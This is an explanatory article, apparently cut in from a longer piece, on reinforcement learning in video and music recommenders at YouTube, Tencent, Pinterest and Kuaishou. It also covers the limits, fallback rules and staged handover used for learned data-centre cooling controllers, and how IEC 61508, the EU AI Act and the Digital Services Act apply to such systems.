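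The later reward in this example is still watch time. Reinforcement learning counts the chosen measure over a longer period, but the measure can be as poor a proxy for satisfaction as before. The period is also shorter than the literature's common phrase "long-term" suggests. The discount factors in the systems below include 0.95 and 0.75 per recommendation, so a reward ten recommendations later counts for 60 per cent of its value with the first and 6 per cent with the second. Slow changes in satisfaction come far too late to count for much with either.

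### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned policy that serves as one of YouTube's candidate generators. A recurrent neural network reads the user's history event by event and condenses it into a state s. The policy π(a | s) then assigns a probability to each of several million videos. The reward for a recommended video is zero if the user does not click it, and otherwise depends on what the user did. The software adds up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.

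REINFORCE, an older general-purpose algorithm, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It assumes that the policy being trained chose those actions, but at YouTube, earlier versions of the policy and different recommenders chose most of the actions in the training data. Chen and colleagues simulated the effect with ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on. The policy that collected the training data showed the worst items most often. Without a correction, the new policy ends up showing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item then gets about 4.5 per cent of recommendations, the same share as the worst, and the items in the middle get the most.

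The correction divides the new policy's probability for each logged video by the logging policy's probability, β, and weights the example by the result:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

R_t is the reward that followed the video, and ∇ log π is the change to the network that would make the video more likely to be shown. A video that the old system seldom showed but the new policy is more likely to show gets a larger weight, which makes up for its rarity in the logs. In the simulation, the corrected policy finds the best item. YouTube could not record β for all its recommenders, so the team trained a second output of the same network to estimate it.

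An exact correction would also multiply by the ratio for every later step. If the ratio were 2 at each of ten steps, the product would be 1,024, and a few lucky sessions could dominate training. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step, which introduces a small bias, and cap that ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent, probably because the policy overfitted to a few logged choices that happened to earn high rewards.

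### The correction for slates

The formula above trains a policy to choose one good video, but YouTube shows many at once. Chen and colleagues make two assumptions to keep the problem manageable. A user interacts with at most one item on the slate, and the expected return from an item does not depend on which other items appear beside it. The policy fills the slate by drawing K times from π and removing duplicates. An item fails to appear only if all K draws miss it, so its probability of appearing is

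$$p_K = 1 - (1-\pi)^K$$

The training should raise the reward from items that appear on the slate, so p_K replaces π in the correction formula. The term for each example becomes (p_K/β) R ∇ log p_K. Since ∇ log p_K equals ∇p_K divided by p_K, the two p_K cancel and leave (1/β) R ∇p_K. The chain rule gives ∇p_K = (dp_K/dπ) ∇π, and ∇π equals π ∇ log π. The result is the original term multiplied by one new factor:

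$$\frac{dp_K}{d\pi} = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

The production system used K = 16. For an unlikely item with π = 0.001, the factor is 16 × 0.999¹⁵, or about 15.8, so training raises the item's probability almost 16 times as strongly as the single-item formula would. This item appears on only 1.6 per cent of slates. For a likely item with π = 0.3, the factor is 16 × 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.08. Sixteen draws already include this item 99.7 per cent of the time, so making it likelier would gain almost nothing. Training therefore barely raises its probability, which leaves probability for other good items.

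Both assumptions are simplifications. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem by saying that users may interact with more than one item on a page. The second assumption implies that two nearly identical videos don't compete for the same viewer, so any adjustment for variety has to happen later in the pipeline.

The team tested the parts separately in live experiments, each lasting several days. The single-item correction produced no significant change in watch time, but users viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues take the extra views as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but the experiment did not measure enjoyment. The slate correction raised total watch time by 0.85 per cent over the single-item correction, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent. In a later five-day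 comparison, setting K back to 1 lowered watch time by 0.66 per cent, which supports the slate correction's watch-time result. Rawat points out that the gains cannot be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

### SlateQ: valuing a slate through its items

At YouTube, Ie and colleagues instead estimated Q(s, A), the long-term value of showing the set of items A, called a slate, in state s. There are far too many possible slates to learn the value of each one separately, so their method, SlateQ, calculates a slate's value from the values of its items. It too needs two assumptions.

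- The user chooses a single item from the slate, or nothing. This suits a service where people watch one video at a time, because software can treat a return to the slate as a new decision.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the chosen item. The items that the user passes over have no effect.

Write P(i | s, A) for the probability that the user picks item i, and Q̄(s, i) for the long-term value once the user has picked it. Choosing nothing counts as an item too. The value of the slate is then

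$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

Suppose a user's tendency to choose each option is 3 for video A, 2 for B, 5 for C and 5 for nothing, and the chance of each choice is its share of the total for the options available. The long-term values are 10 minutes for A, 20 for B, 5 for C and 4 for nothing, since the user may come back. On a slate of A and B, the chances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the slate is worth 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 minutes. A slate of the two most clickable videos, A and C, is worth only 5.8 minutes, because C draws clicks away from better items. To compare slates this way, the software has to learn one value per item and a model of how people choose. Most recommenders already have such a model in their click predictions.

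Finding the best slate exactly requires solving a linear program. The live system approximated this by sorting videos by their tendency to be chosen multiplied by their long-term value. In a simulation with 1,140 possible slates, SlateQ raised engagement by 6.3 per cent over random recommendations, while a method that treated each slate as a separate action raised it by 2.2 per cent. SlateQ also outperformed a short-sighted recommender when simulated users chose differently from how SlateQ assumed. The simulations' design favours planning, because good content extends a simulated user's session.

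In a three-week live test, a small share of users on YouTube's homepage saw the new ranking. The team replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with the long-term estimate and kept the production system's network design, inputs and other predictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the longer horizon well. Engagement time per session rose consistently and significantly. Ie and colleagues chart the increase over the three weeks but give no overall figure.

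The second assumption makes assurance harder. Ie and colleagues concede that a thumbnail nobody clicks may still arouse curiosity. It might also disturb someone, and SlateQ would attach no value to that effect.

### Learning the weights between predicted responses

Tencent left the prediction of responses to supervised learning and used reinforcement learning only to combine the predictions. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, describe the method, which runs on a large short-video platform. In slightly altered notation, each video's final score is

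$$f = \sum_{i} w_i \log(o_i + b_i)$$

Here o_i is a predicted response, b_i is a small constant set by hand, and w_i is the weight that the learned policy chooses. Suppose the network predicts that a user has an 80 per cent chance of finishing video X and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, while the chances for video Y are 50 and 4 per cent. With a weight of 1 on finishing and 0.2 on sharing, X scores higher. If the weight on sharing rises to 0.5, Y scores higher.

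The policy's action is to set 12 such weights based on the user's profile and last 500 videos. This resembles the supervisory role of the cooling controllers, and it avoids the enormous action set that would result from choosing directly among millions of videos.

The reward for each step is a weighted sum of what the user did, including play time, how much of the video they watched, likes, shares and comments. Zhang and colleagues set the reward weights by analysing how each behaviour related to later time in the app. They then trained the policy on logged sessions. Unconstrained methods trained this way tend to assign unrealistically high values to actions missing from the data, so the team used batch-constrained Q-learning. One network generates possible actions, which are sets of weights similar to those in the logs. A second adjusts each weight by at most 0.15, and a third picks the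 set with the highest estimated long-term value. An unconstrained alternative produced such extreme weights that the team chose not to test it on users.

The team collected new data from two groups of users and trained on equal amounts from each. One group received randomly drawn weights, and the other received the weights the policy chose, with a little noise added. A version trained only on data from the random group increased time in the app by 0.9 per cent but lowered the rate of positive interactions by 1.3 per cent.

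The month-long A/B tests compared learned policies with weights found by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that gives every user the same weights. The standard learned policy increased time in the app by 2.2 per cent and the rate of positive interactions by 9.1 per cent. The gains the company highlights, 2.55 and 9.65 per cent, came from a variant that rewarded interactions more. Another learned policy raised interactions by 16 per cent but reduced time in the app by 0.5 per cent, so a company that looked only at interactions would have picked the wrong policy by its own standards.

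Unlike the baseline, the new policy both planned ahead and gave each user personal weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from planning. A third method with personal weights but no planning improved both measures by only about 0.4 per cent. This suggests that personalisation alone explains little of the gain, although the third method also used a simpler network and was trained differently. Running Tencent's method with the discount factor set to zero would have shown how much planning contributed.

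### Starting from the production model at Pinterest

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Pinterest tried to make reinforcement learning easier to adopt. They started from a supervised network that already predicted whether a user would watch a video, watch it for at least ten seconds, save it, hide it or leave. They used this network to simulate users' responses and to initialise the weights of the network that learns long-term values. Before any further training, the new policy therefore ranked videos by their predicted chance of a save, exactly as the baseline did.

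The policy then trains on simulated sessions. In 80 per cent of decisions it picks the video with the highest estimated value. In the rest it picks at random from the top quarter, favouring videos with higher estimated values. The reward is the predicted probability of a save. A reward of 1 for a simulated save and 0 otherwise proved too noisy, and in a small trial with 100 users the policy had learned nothing after 500,000 samples.

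The A/B test covered 40 million users and compared the policy with ranking by predicted saves alone. Under the policy, the number of videos users watched rose by 8.9 per cent, the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.8 per cent, and the number they saved rose by 3.7 per cent. Ben Ayed and colleagues report no change in diversity or fairness and do not state how long the test ran.

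These are the largest live gains in watching among the systems here, and the baseline probably accounts for part of them. A simulated session ends when the network predicts that the user will leave, so the policy can collect more reward by keeping the user in the session. The baseline ignored the predictions for watching and leaving. A one-step ranker that gave them some weight might have captured some of the gain, and most large services already combine several predictions.

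The simulator also limits what the policy can learn. Ben Ayed and colleagues argue that basing rewards on the existing model keeps the policy close to proven behaviour. But a policy that maximises a model's predictions may also favour situations where those predictions are too high. Live testing is the main safeguard against this, and in this case viewing increased more in live tests than in simulation.

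### Reinforcement learning in generative recommenders

Some newer systems replace much of the pipeline with one network that generates a short sequence of codes identifying a video or other item, much as a language model generates words. Developers first train the network to reproduce users' past choices. They then often add reinforcement learning, in which the network produces several candidate outputs, a reward function scores them and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

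The Chinese video platform Kuaishou uses such a network for push notifications. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which recommends both videos and their creators. Its reinforcement-learning stage uses rewards from real user feedback, because a click mostly shows initial interest. The company reports 0.181 per cent more daily active users after deployment. This metric reflects whether people return, which watch time within one session does not, but an unwelcome notification can also bring someone back.

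A generative recommender trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a reward model, in effect the ranker, rather than to maximise long-term reward. The paper adds that a related system, OneRec-Think, uses reinforcement learning mostly to improve its prediction of the next interaction, so by its account all three are one-step methods.

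Matveev and colleagues train a music retriever that plans across a session, with a reward of 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. They extend YouTube's correction by multiplying the ratios over several steps, and estimate that the retriever earns higher session rewards than supervised baselines. They base these estimates on logged data and a model of user feedback, and did not run a live test.

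### Which systems plan ahead

A full sequential method counts rewards from later decisions and learns how the current action affects them. The table applies this definition to the systems above, except HGenPush.

| System | What the policy chooses | Later reward it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube REINFORCE (Chen and colleagues) | Candidate videos | The next 4–10 hours | Sequential reward, one-step correction |
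| SlateQ on YouTube (Ie and colleagues) | Order of videos on the homepage | Later visits, up to a fixed number of days | Sequential |
| Tencent (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 weights | The rest of the session, discounted at 0.95 | Sequential |
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | Next video | The rest of a simulated session, discounted at 0.75 | Sequential, learned in a simulator |
| Music retriever (Matveev and colleagues) | Next track | The rest of the session, discounted at 0.9 | Sequential, offline results only |
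| OneRec, OxygenREC, OneRec-Think | Generated recommendations | None, by Matveev and colleagues' account | One-step |

YouTube's REINFORCE system falls between the two types. It credits a video with hours of later activity, but that activity took place under the old recommenders, and the shortened correction does not account for how the new policy would have continued the session. Tencent's method is sequential in form, but the company's data averaged only about 3.6 interactions per session, so each session has few later interactions to plan for.

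### Why many operators stay with supervised learning

Rewards are the first difficulty. A supervised network learns from clear examples, such as whether a user clicked a video. A sequential method has to work out how one recommendation affected hours of later behaviour, even though the user may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a train arriving. Likes and shares are more informative but rare. Someone also has to decide how much to reward each behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding play time may lead to longer videos, while rewarding completion may lead to shorter ones.

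The size of the catalogue makes this worse, since most users have seen only a tiny fraction of the items and the catalogue keeps changing. A supervised model can generalise across items too, but it only has to predict their immediate appeal. A sequential method also has to learn how each item changes what the user does next.

Exploration could fill the gaps in the data, but it would give users some worse recommendations. Chen and colleagues ruled out choosing videos at random because YouTube would probably end up showing inappropriate ones. Instead, they sampled from the videos that the policy already rated highly, showed the resulting recommendations to 5 per cent of users and trained on the results. Watch time in that group rose by only 0.07 per cent, though they expected a larger gain from a full launch. Sampling this way reveals little about videos that the policy wrongly rates as poor.

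Evaluation may be the most practical obstacle to using reinforcement learning in recommenders. An engineer can check a new click predictor against last week's clicks in an afternoon. But the logs do not show how users would have responded to the slates (sets of recommended items) that a new policy would choose, so most developers rely on A/B tests, according to Matveev and colleagues. Each test takes days or weeks and exposes real people to a policy that may be worse than the current one.

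The case for reinforcement learning depends on the gains measured in live use. SlateQ's gain is probably the most persuasive, because its baseline was a well-tuned production system and little changed except the time horizon. SlateQ, RecoMind and Tencent's method all depend on supervised predictions of how users respond, so an operator trying reinforcement learning first needs a good supervised recommender. An operator with a good supervised recommender can also keep it and train it on a slower outcome, such as whether the user comes back the following week.

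## What do operators and regulators require before a controller goes live?

A learned controller can respect only the limits that someone has written down for it. In many buildings, staff know some limits that nobody has written down, so before the two Trane trials Luo and colleagues had to draw up a list with Trane and the facility managers. A recommender company, by contrast, can test a new policy on a small share of its users within days, so its requirements are mostly measures that must not get worse. European law also treats the two cases differently and will probably require very little of most energy optimisers.

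### Writing down a cooling plant's limits

The list had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The controller had to satisfy every action constraint every time, but the managers accepted small breaches of the observation constraints. A penalty for each breach would have let the controller trade it off against the energy saved, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to decide how large the penalties should be.

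The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a limit, but they found it much harder to list every limit in advance because they had never had to state them as inequalities that software could evaluate. The problem had probably gone unnoticed under the old rules, which kept returning to the same few settings and so tested few of the limits. A controller that searches widely will find combinations of settings that no operator has seen.

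Some limits were complicated even on their own. One had this form:

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\ \min\big(l_1,\ l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

Luo and colleagues explain only that t₁ is a temperature and that the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values chosen by the manager. The formula appears to set a limit that varies with another measurement. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants water at 50°F when it is 60°F or cooler outside and at 42°F when it is 80°F or hotter, with the target changing linearly in between. The manager also allows 3 degrees of tolerance, up to a ceiling of 52°F. At 70°F outside, the target is 46°F, so the limit is 49°F. At 50°F outside, the target is 50°F and the tolerance would raise the limit to 53°F, but the ceiling holds it at 52°F. The manager has to supply six numbers to specify this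 rule, even if they have always thought of it as "colder water on hot days".

Even a correct limit can fail if the sensor data are wrong. While cleaning the data, the team found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits. If a maximum of 45°F is compared with a sensor that reports in Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes because 20 is less than 45. The team compiled a checklist of the faults it found at the first site, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

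Limits that each made sense alone could together rule out every action. For example, one limit might require at least 3,000 gallons of condenser water a minute whenever two chillers run, another might cap each pump at 1,400 gallons a minute, and a third might keep the last of three pumps in reserve. Two pumps deliver at most 2,800 gallons a minute, so no action is permitted with two chillers running. Luo and colleagues discovered such conflicts when the controller returned no action in some five-minute steps. They then traced the limits responsible and worked out a correction with Trane.

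They found other limits that were too tight by comparing the controller's decisions with the baseline's. Several times, the baseline had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane relaxed those limits. The comparison works well for finding limits stricter than existing practice, but it is much less useful for finding missing limits, because a missing limit never blocks an action.

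The team kept the existing system in charge of the order in which the chillers start. This order could change only every few weeks, and the plant had to share running hours among the chillers over a similar period, so the controller would have had to predict weeks ahead to choose it. Withholding a decision from the controller is a simple safety measure, and the only drawback is losing any savings the controller might have made by making that decision.

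The managers also expected the learned controller to match the baseline within a few weeks. Before deploying a new version of the prediction model, the team checked whether its predictions responded sensibly to changes in the settings. Engineers had written down a few dozen expected relationships, such as how energy use should change when a chiller's setpoint rises by half a degree. The average error across these relationships became the main criterion for deployment. A model with a higher overall prediction error could still pass, because the team cared more about how accurately it predicted the effects of changing the settings.

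### Returning control to the baseline

Trane's baseline rules controlled each plant by default. The learned controller could send commands, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch in the building management system.

Control returned to the baseline automatically if the controller breached a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a software bug or a conflict between limits. Either the development team or Trane could also stop the controller if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After such a stop, only Trane could let it resume, by flipping the switch again.

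The first automatic rule acts after a breach and limits how long it lasts, so its value depends on how quickly the baseline can bring the plant back within limits. The baseline also has to start from whatever state the learned controller left the plant in. If the learned controller has just switched off a chiller, for instance, the two-hour rule on stopping and starting chillers may delay the baseline in restarting it. Luo and colleagues do not report how often either rule returned control to the baseline or how large a breach they tolerated for each limit, figures that would help another building owner judge the arrangement.

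### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the controller in Google's data centres, two of which apply before a command takes effect. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the chosen action against limits the operators have defined, and the data centre's local control system checks the command again against its own limits.

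The next two safeguards work continuously. Software checks whether the controller is breaking any limit, and the cloud service and the data centre stay in constant communication. The remaining four are for leaving automatic control. If the controller breaks a limit, the system switches to what Google calls a neutral state, and it does so gradually to avoid sudden changes. Ordinary rules serve as a backup, and the operators can override the controller at any time.

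The double check protects against faults in the cloud software or the connection, because the local system can reject a command even if the cloud has approved it. It protects less well against errors that both checks share, such as a limit that an operator has set too high in both places or a faulty sensor that both checks use. Gamble and Gao do not explain how independently the two sets of limits were drawn up.

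Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but its post gives no criteria for doing so. Each widening is in effect a new decision to go live, because the controller will face conditions on which it has less data. The post describes how the safeguards were designed, but not how often they were triggered. A rarely used failover might mean that the controller behaves well, or that the thresholds are too loose.

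### Handing over in stages

Google handed over control in stages, moving from written recommendations in 2016 to direct control by 2018. Building engineers sometimes follow a similar route with digital twins, which are computer models that receive live data from the building they represent. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe how the twin at first only monitors the plant and helps with diagnosis, while the existing management system keeps control. Later, the twin forecasts conditions and suggests setpoints, which the management system applies through its usual control loops.

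Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, set out a more detailed plan for liquid-cooled supercomputers. The team comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and its simulator builds on a model of the cooling system of Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The plan has four phases:

1. Operators train the controller in the simulator and develop the rules that will stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
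2. They test the controller, and the simulator's own accuracy, on a small physical cooling system.
3. They run the controller in shadow mode in a real data centre. It receives live data and calculates commands, but the software only records them and compares them with those of the existing system.
4. They give the controller supervised command of a small, non-critical part of the cooling equipment, and extend its control if this goes well.

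This deployment is planned. All published control results come from the simulator, and Naug and colleagues describe the physical test as the next step.

Each phase covers a weakness of the one before it. The physical test shows where the simulator is wrong, and shadow mode adds the real building's load, weather and sensor faults. In shadow mode the equipment follows other commands, so only the fourth phase shows how the building responds to the controller's own.

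However, the simulations also give a reason for caution about the fourth phase. Naug and colleagues measured how often groups of servers stayed between 20 and 40°C. When conventional rules controlled everything, the servers were in this range 76.9 per cent of the time, and the cooling towers used 237 kW on average. The researchers then used a learned controller for the cooling towers only and left the server cabinets under the old rules. With one learning algorithm, the time in range rose slightly to 79.2 per cent, but the towers' power also rose to 246 kW. The researchers attribute the increase in power to aggressive valve movements by the old rules. With another algorithm, the towers' power fell to 208 kW, but the servers were in range only 44.6 per cent of the time.

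When learned controllers ran both the towers and the cabinets, the best version kept the servers in range 95.6 per cent of the time and used 207 kW. So a partial handover, which mixes old and new control, can perform worse than either one alone. An operator following the plan would need to simulate that mix before the fourth phase and choose a part of the plant with little influence on the rest. The conventional rules may also be a poor fallback, because returning control to them in this simulation would have left the servers out of range almost a quarter of the time.

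*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, proposes a system that continues to check every command after the handover. Several learned policies each propose an action, and a digital twin simulates the proposals under current conditions and corrects those that would break a limit. An expert can then approve the best one, change it or choose a more cautious policy. The limits come from the data centre's service agreement, which requires the air entering the servers to stay between 18 and 27°C and between 30 and 60 per cent relative humidity.

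The proposal has been tested only in simulation, where it saved about 4 per cent of cooling energy and never left the agreed range. The team calibrated the twin against records from a real data centre and reports average errors of 0.5 to 2.9 per cent for quantities such as the cooling load and the chillers' power. It does not give an error for the temperature of the air entering the servers, one of the two quantities the agreement limits. An operator would want that figure before relying on the twin to approve commands.

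The expert's approval is optional in the published procedure, and making it compulsory would be hard. Google's operators stopped implementing recommendations by hand because it took too much effort. An expert who has to approve commands every few minutes may also start approving them without much thought.

Operators seem to have become more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, in which the share of respondents who would trust AI's decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. They attribute the fall to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand. Shadow mode may help with both concerns, because operators can compare the controller's decisions with their own before relying on them.

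### Launch rules for recommenders

Recommender companies usually decide on a launch from the results of an A/B test. A typical rule requires a gain on the main target, such as watch time, and no loss on a set of guardrail metrics. Guardrail metrics might include complaints, hidden videos, app crashes or the share of users who return the following week. "No loss" needs a tolerance, because no test can prove that a change is exactly zero. If every measure is oriented so that higher is better, the rule can be written as

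$$\text{launch if}\quad L(\Delta) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad L(\delta_j) > -m_j \;\text{ for every guardrail } j$$

Here Δ is the change in the main target, δ_j is the change in guardrail j, L is the lower end of the range of values compatible with the test, and m_j is the largest loss the company will accept. Suppose watch time rises by 0.8 per cent (range 0.5 to 1.1) and a satisfaction score falls by 0.1 per cent (range from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 0.2). The change fails if the company accepts losses of up to 0.3 per cent, because the test has not ruled out a loss of 0.4, but it passes if the company accepts losses of up to 0.5 per cent. Outsiders rarely learn what tolerance the company has chosen.

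The companies' own papers show that whether a policy passes depends on which measures count as guardrails. The Tencent policy that raised interactions but reduced time in the app would pass if interactions were the target and time had no protection, but fail if the company refused any loss of time. YouTube kept its slate correction as the baseline for later tests even though users viewed slightly fewer videos, so the team evidently did not require that views never fall. That may have been sensible, since people who watch longer videos have time for fewer of them.

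Guardrail metrics resemble a plant's observation constraints, because nobody can measure either until the policy has acted. But a plant's temperature limit applies at every moment, while a guardrail metric is normally an average over all users in the test. If complaints rise by 20 per cent among 1 per cent of users, and those users normally complain as often as anyone else, total complaints rise by only 0.2 per cent. A rule based on the total could approve the change even though it made the service worse for that group. A company can define separate guardrails for particular groups, such as teenagers, but only for groups it has thought to check.

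A recommender's action constraints are eligibility filters, which remove barred items and work best outside the learned ranking. A filter applied before ranking excludes a barred item whatever its score would be, whereas a high enough predicted watch time can outweigh a penalty inside the ranker. The filter still depends on a person or another learned model labelling the item correctly.

Companies also limit the damage a bad policy can do before anyone notices. YouTube, for example, first tested SlateQ on a small share of users. After a launch, engineers can keep the previous policy available and switch users back to it if a guardrail metric worsens.

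Rollback is quicker for a recommender than for a cooling plant, where the equipment needs time to settle. But rollback restores only the software. Users have already seen the withdrawn policy's recommendations, and their responses are in the logs. If the company trains its next model on those logs, the withdrawn policy will still influence what the service shows.

### Safety standards and learned software

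Engineers in industries with dangerous machinery rely on functional safety standards, chiefly IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Under this standard, they identify a hazard, such as a boiler exceeding its pressure limit, and define a safety function that must prevent it, such as shutting off the fuel. The greater the risk, the more reliable the function must be. If a function is needed less than once a year, its chance of failing when needed must be below one in ten at the lowest of four levels and below one in 10,000 at the highest.

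Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from records of similar valves. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so the standard concentrates on how it is developed. Developers have to write down requirements, trace each part of the program back to them, and review and test the result.

A neural network fits this process badly because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers learned from data, and no engineer can trace a requirement to any one of them. The Trane controller's networks also changed every day, so a certificate would have covered only one day's version. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction above the lowest safety level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, offers guidance on how learned components might be used in or around safety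 functions but sets no requirements.

The practical solution is to keep the learned controller out of the safety function. A chiller can have a cut-out that stops the machine before its water freezes, whatever setpoint the controller requests. Engineers can then certify the cut-out by the usual methods and treat the learned controller as an ordinary part of the process. This works only if the cut-out is independent, with its own sensor and means of stopping the machine. It also covers only the hazards that engineers have identified, and no cut-out protects against a controller that keeps a building slightly too warm for months.

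In December 2025, the US cyber-security agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it at all, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a safe way of operating if it fails. The Trane trials had already met several of these principles by including an operator's switch and baseline rules that could run the plant on their own.

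### Does the EU AI Act cover an energy optimiser?

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust.

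The law firm DLA Piper reports that on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that changes when the duties for high-risk AI systems start. According to the European Parliament, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation start on 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, links the earlier date to Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure.

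Whether an energy optimiser falls within the category depends on the term "safety component". Under the compromise text agreed in May, contained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A controller sold to reduce a cooling plant's electricity use closely fits the description of a system without a safety function.

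But a provider cannot rely on this exclusion just by describing its product as an optimiser. According to the Parliament's summary, products that only optimise performance will not automatically face high-risk duties, provided that their failure or malfunction does not pose a risk to health or safety. A fault in a controller that cools an office would usually make people uncomfortable, but a fault in one that controls a hospital's heating or the voltages on a grid could injure someone.

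The European Commission has published draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help service. The table lists some of those closest to the controllers discussed here.

| AI system | Draft classification | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | Direct safety function |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | High-risk | Direct effect on road safety |
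| Analysing traffic flow without changing signals | Not high-risk | Provides insights but no direct protection |
| Detecting anomalies on a grid to support decisions on stability or shutdown | High-risk | Supports critical functions |
| Optimising a grid by forecasting demand | Not high-risk | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicting maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems keep working independently |

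None of the examples is a cooling optimiser, and they support different conclusions about one. A learned cooling controller acts directly on equipment, as the traffic-light controller does, but it usually works alongside separate safety systems, as the grid optimiser does. The comparison with the grid optimiser is probably stronger for a data centre that keeps independent protection in place, and the controller would then not be subject to the high-risk duties. The argument is weaker for a controller that keeps grid voltages within limits, because doing so is part of keeping the grid safe.

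The draft is sometimes hard to apply. Besides the anomaly detector in the table, the Commission describes another that checks grid data and gives the results to a human operator to review, and classes it as not high-risk. The two systems could use the same software. The Commission also classes a forecast of grid imbalances as not high-risk. It accepts that an error could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but considers the link to possible harm too indirect.

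The European Commission calls the examples non-exhaustive and says it may update them. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, describes the category as a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions together. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, three provisions narrowing the term "safety component" start to apply on 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for stand-alone systems. The provisions may concern only AI built into products, but a provider of a stand-alone controller should check which wording applies to it in the meantime.

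### The Digital Services Act and recommenders

The EU regulates large recommenders mainly through the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to public health, children and users' physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must also assess the risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

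This last duty comes closest to a legal requirement before launch, but the company itself first judges whether a new feature is important enough to need an assessment. A large platform may change its ranking many times a year, and each change may seem too small to need its own assessment, even if together they alter the service considerably.

Independent auditors, whom the company chooses and pays, must check each year whether it is meeting its duties. Large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed. The Act does not require them to make this version the default, so the personalised feed can remain the one most people see. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Users can learn from this which signals matter, but an outsider could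 not use the explanation to test the policy.

The Commission has begun to apply these duties to the design of recommenders. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of the social network X to cover the platform's move to a recommender based on the Grok language model. In February, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Act through its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. The Commission argues that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' well-being. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

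TikTok's case concerns a company's duty to investigate a risk, which a launch rule based on guardrail metrics does not cover. A platform can pass all its own guardrails and still breach the Act if it never looked for the harm. But regulators enforce the Act after launch and do not approve each new ranking policy. An investigation can last years, while the policy changes every few weeks.

### What goes unchecked

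The requirements for cooling plants focus on limits and on ways to take back control. They depend heavily on the managers' list and on accurate sensors, and an incomplete list can pass every check described here. Nobody outside the project normally has to confirm the claimed savings. A building owner can demand a fair comparison in the contract, but an optimiser that wastes energy within its limits would break none of the safety rules in this section.

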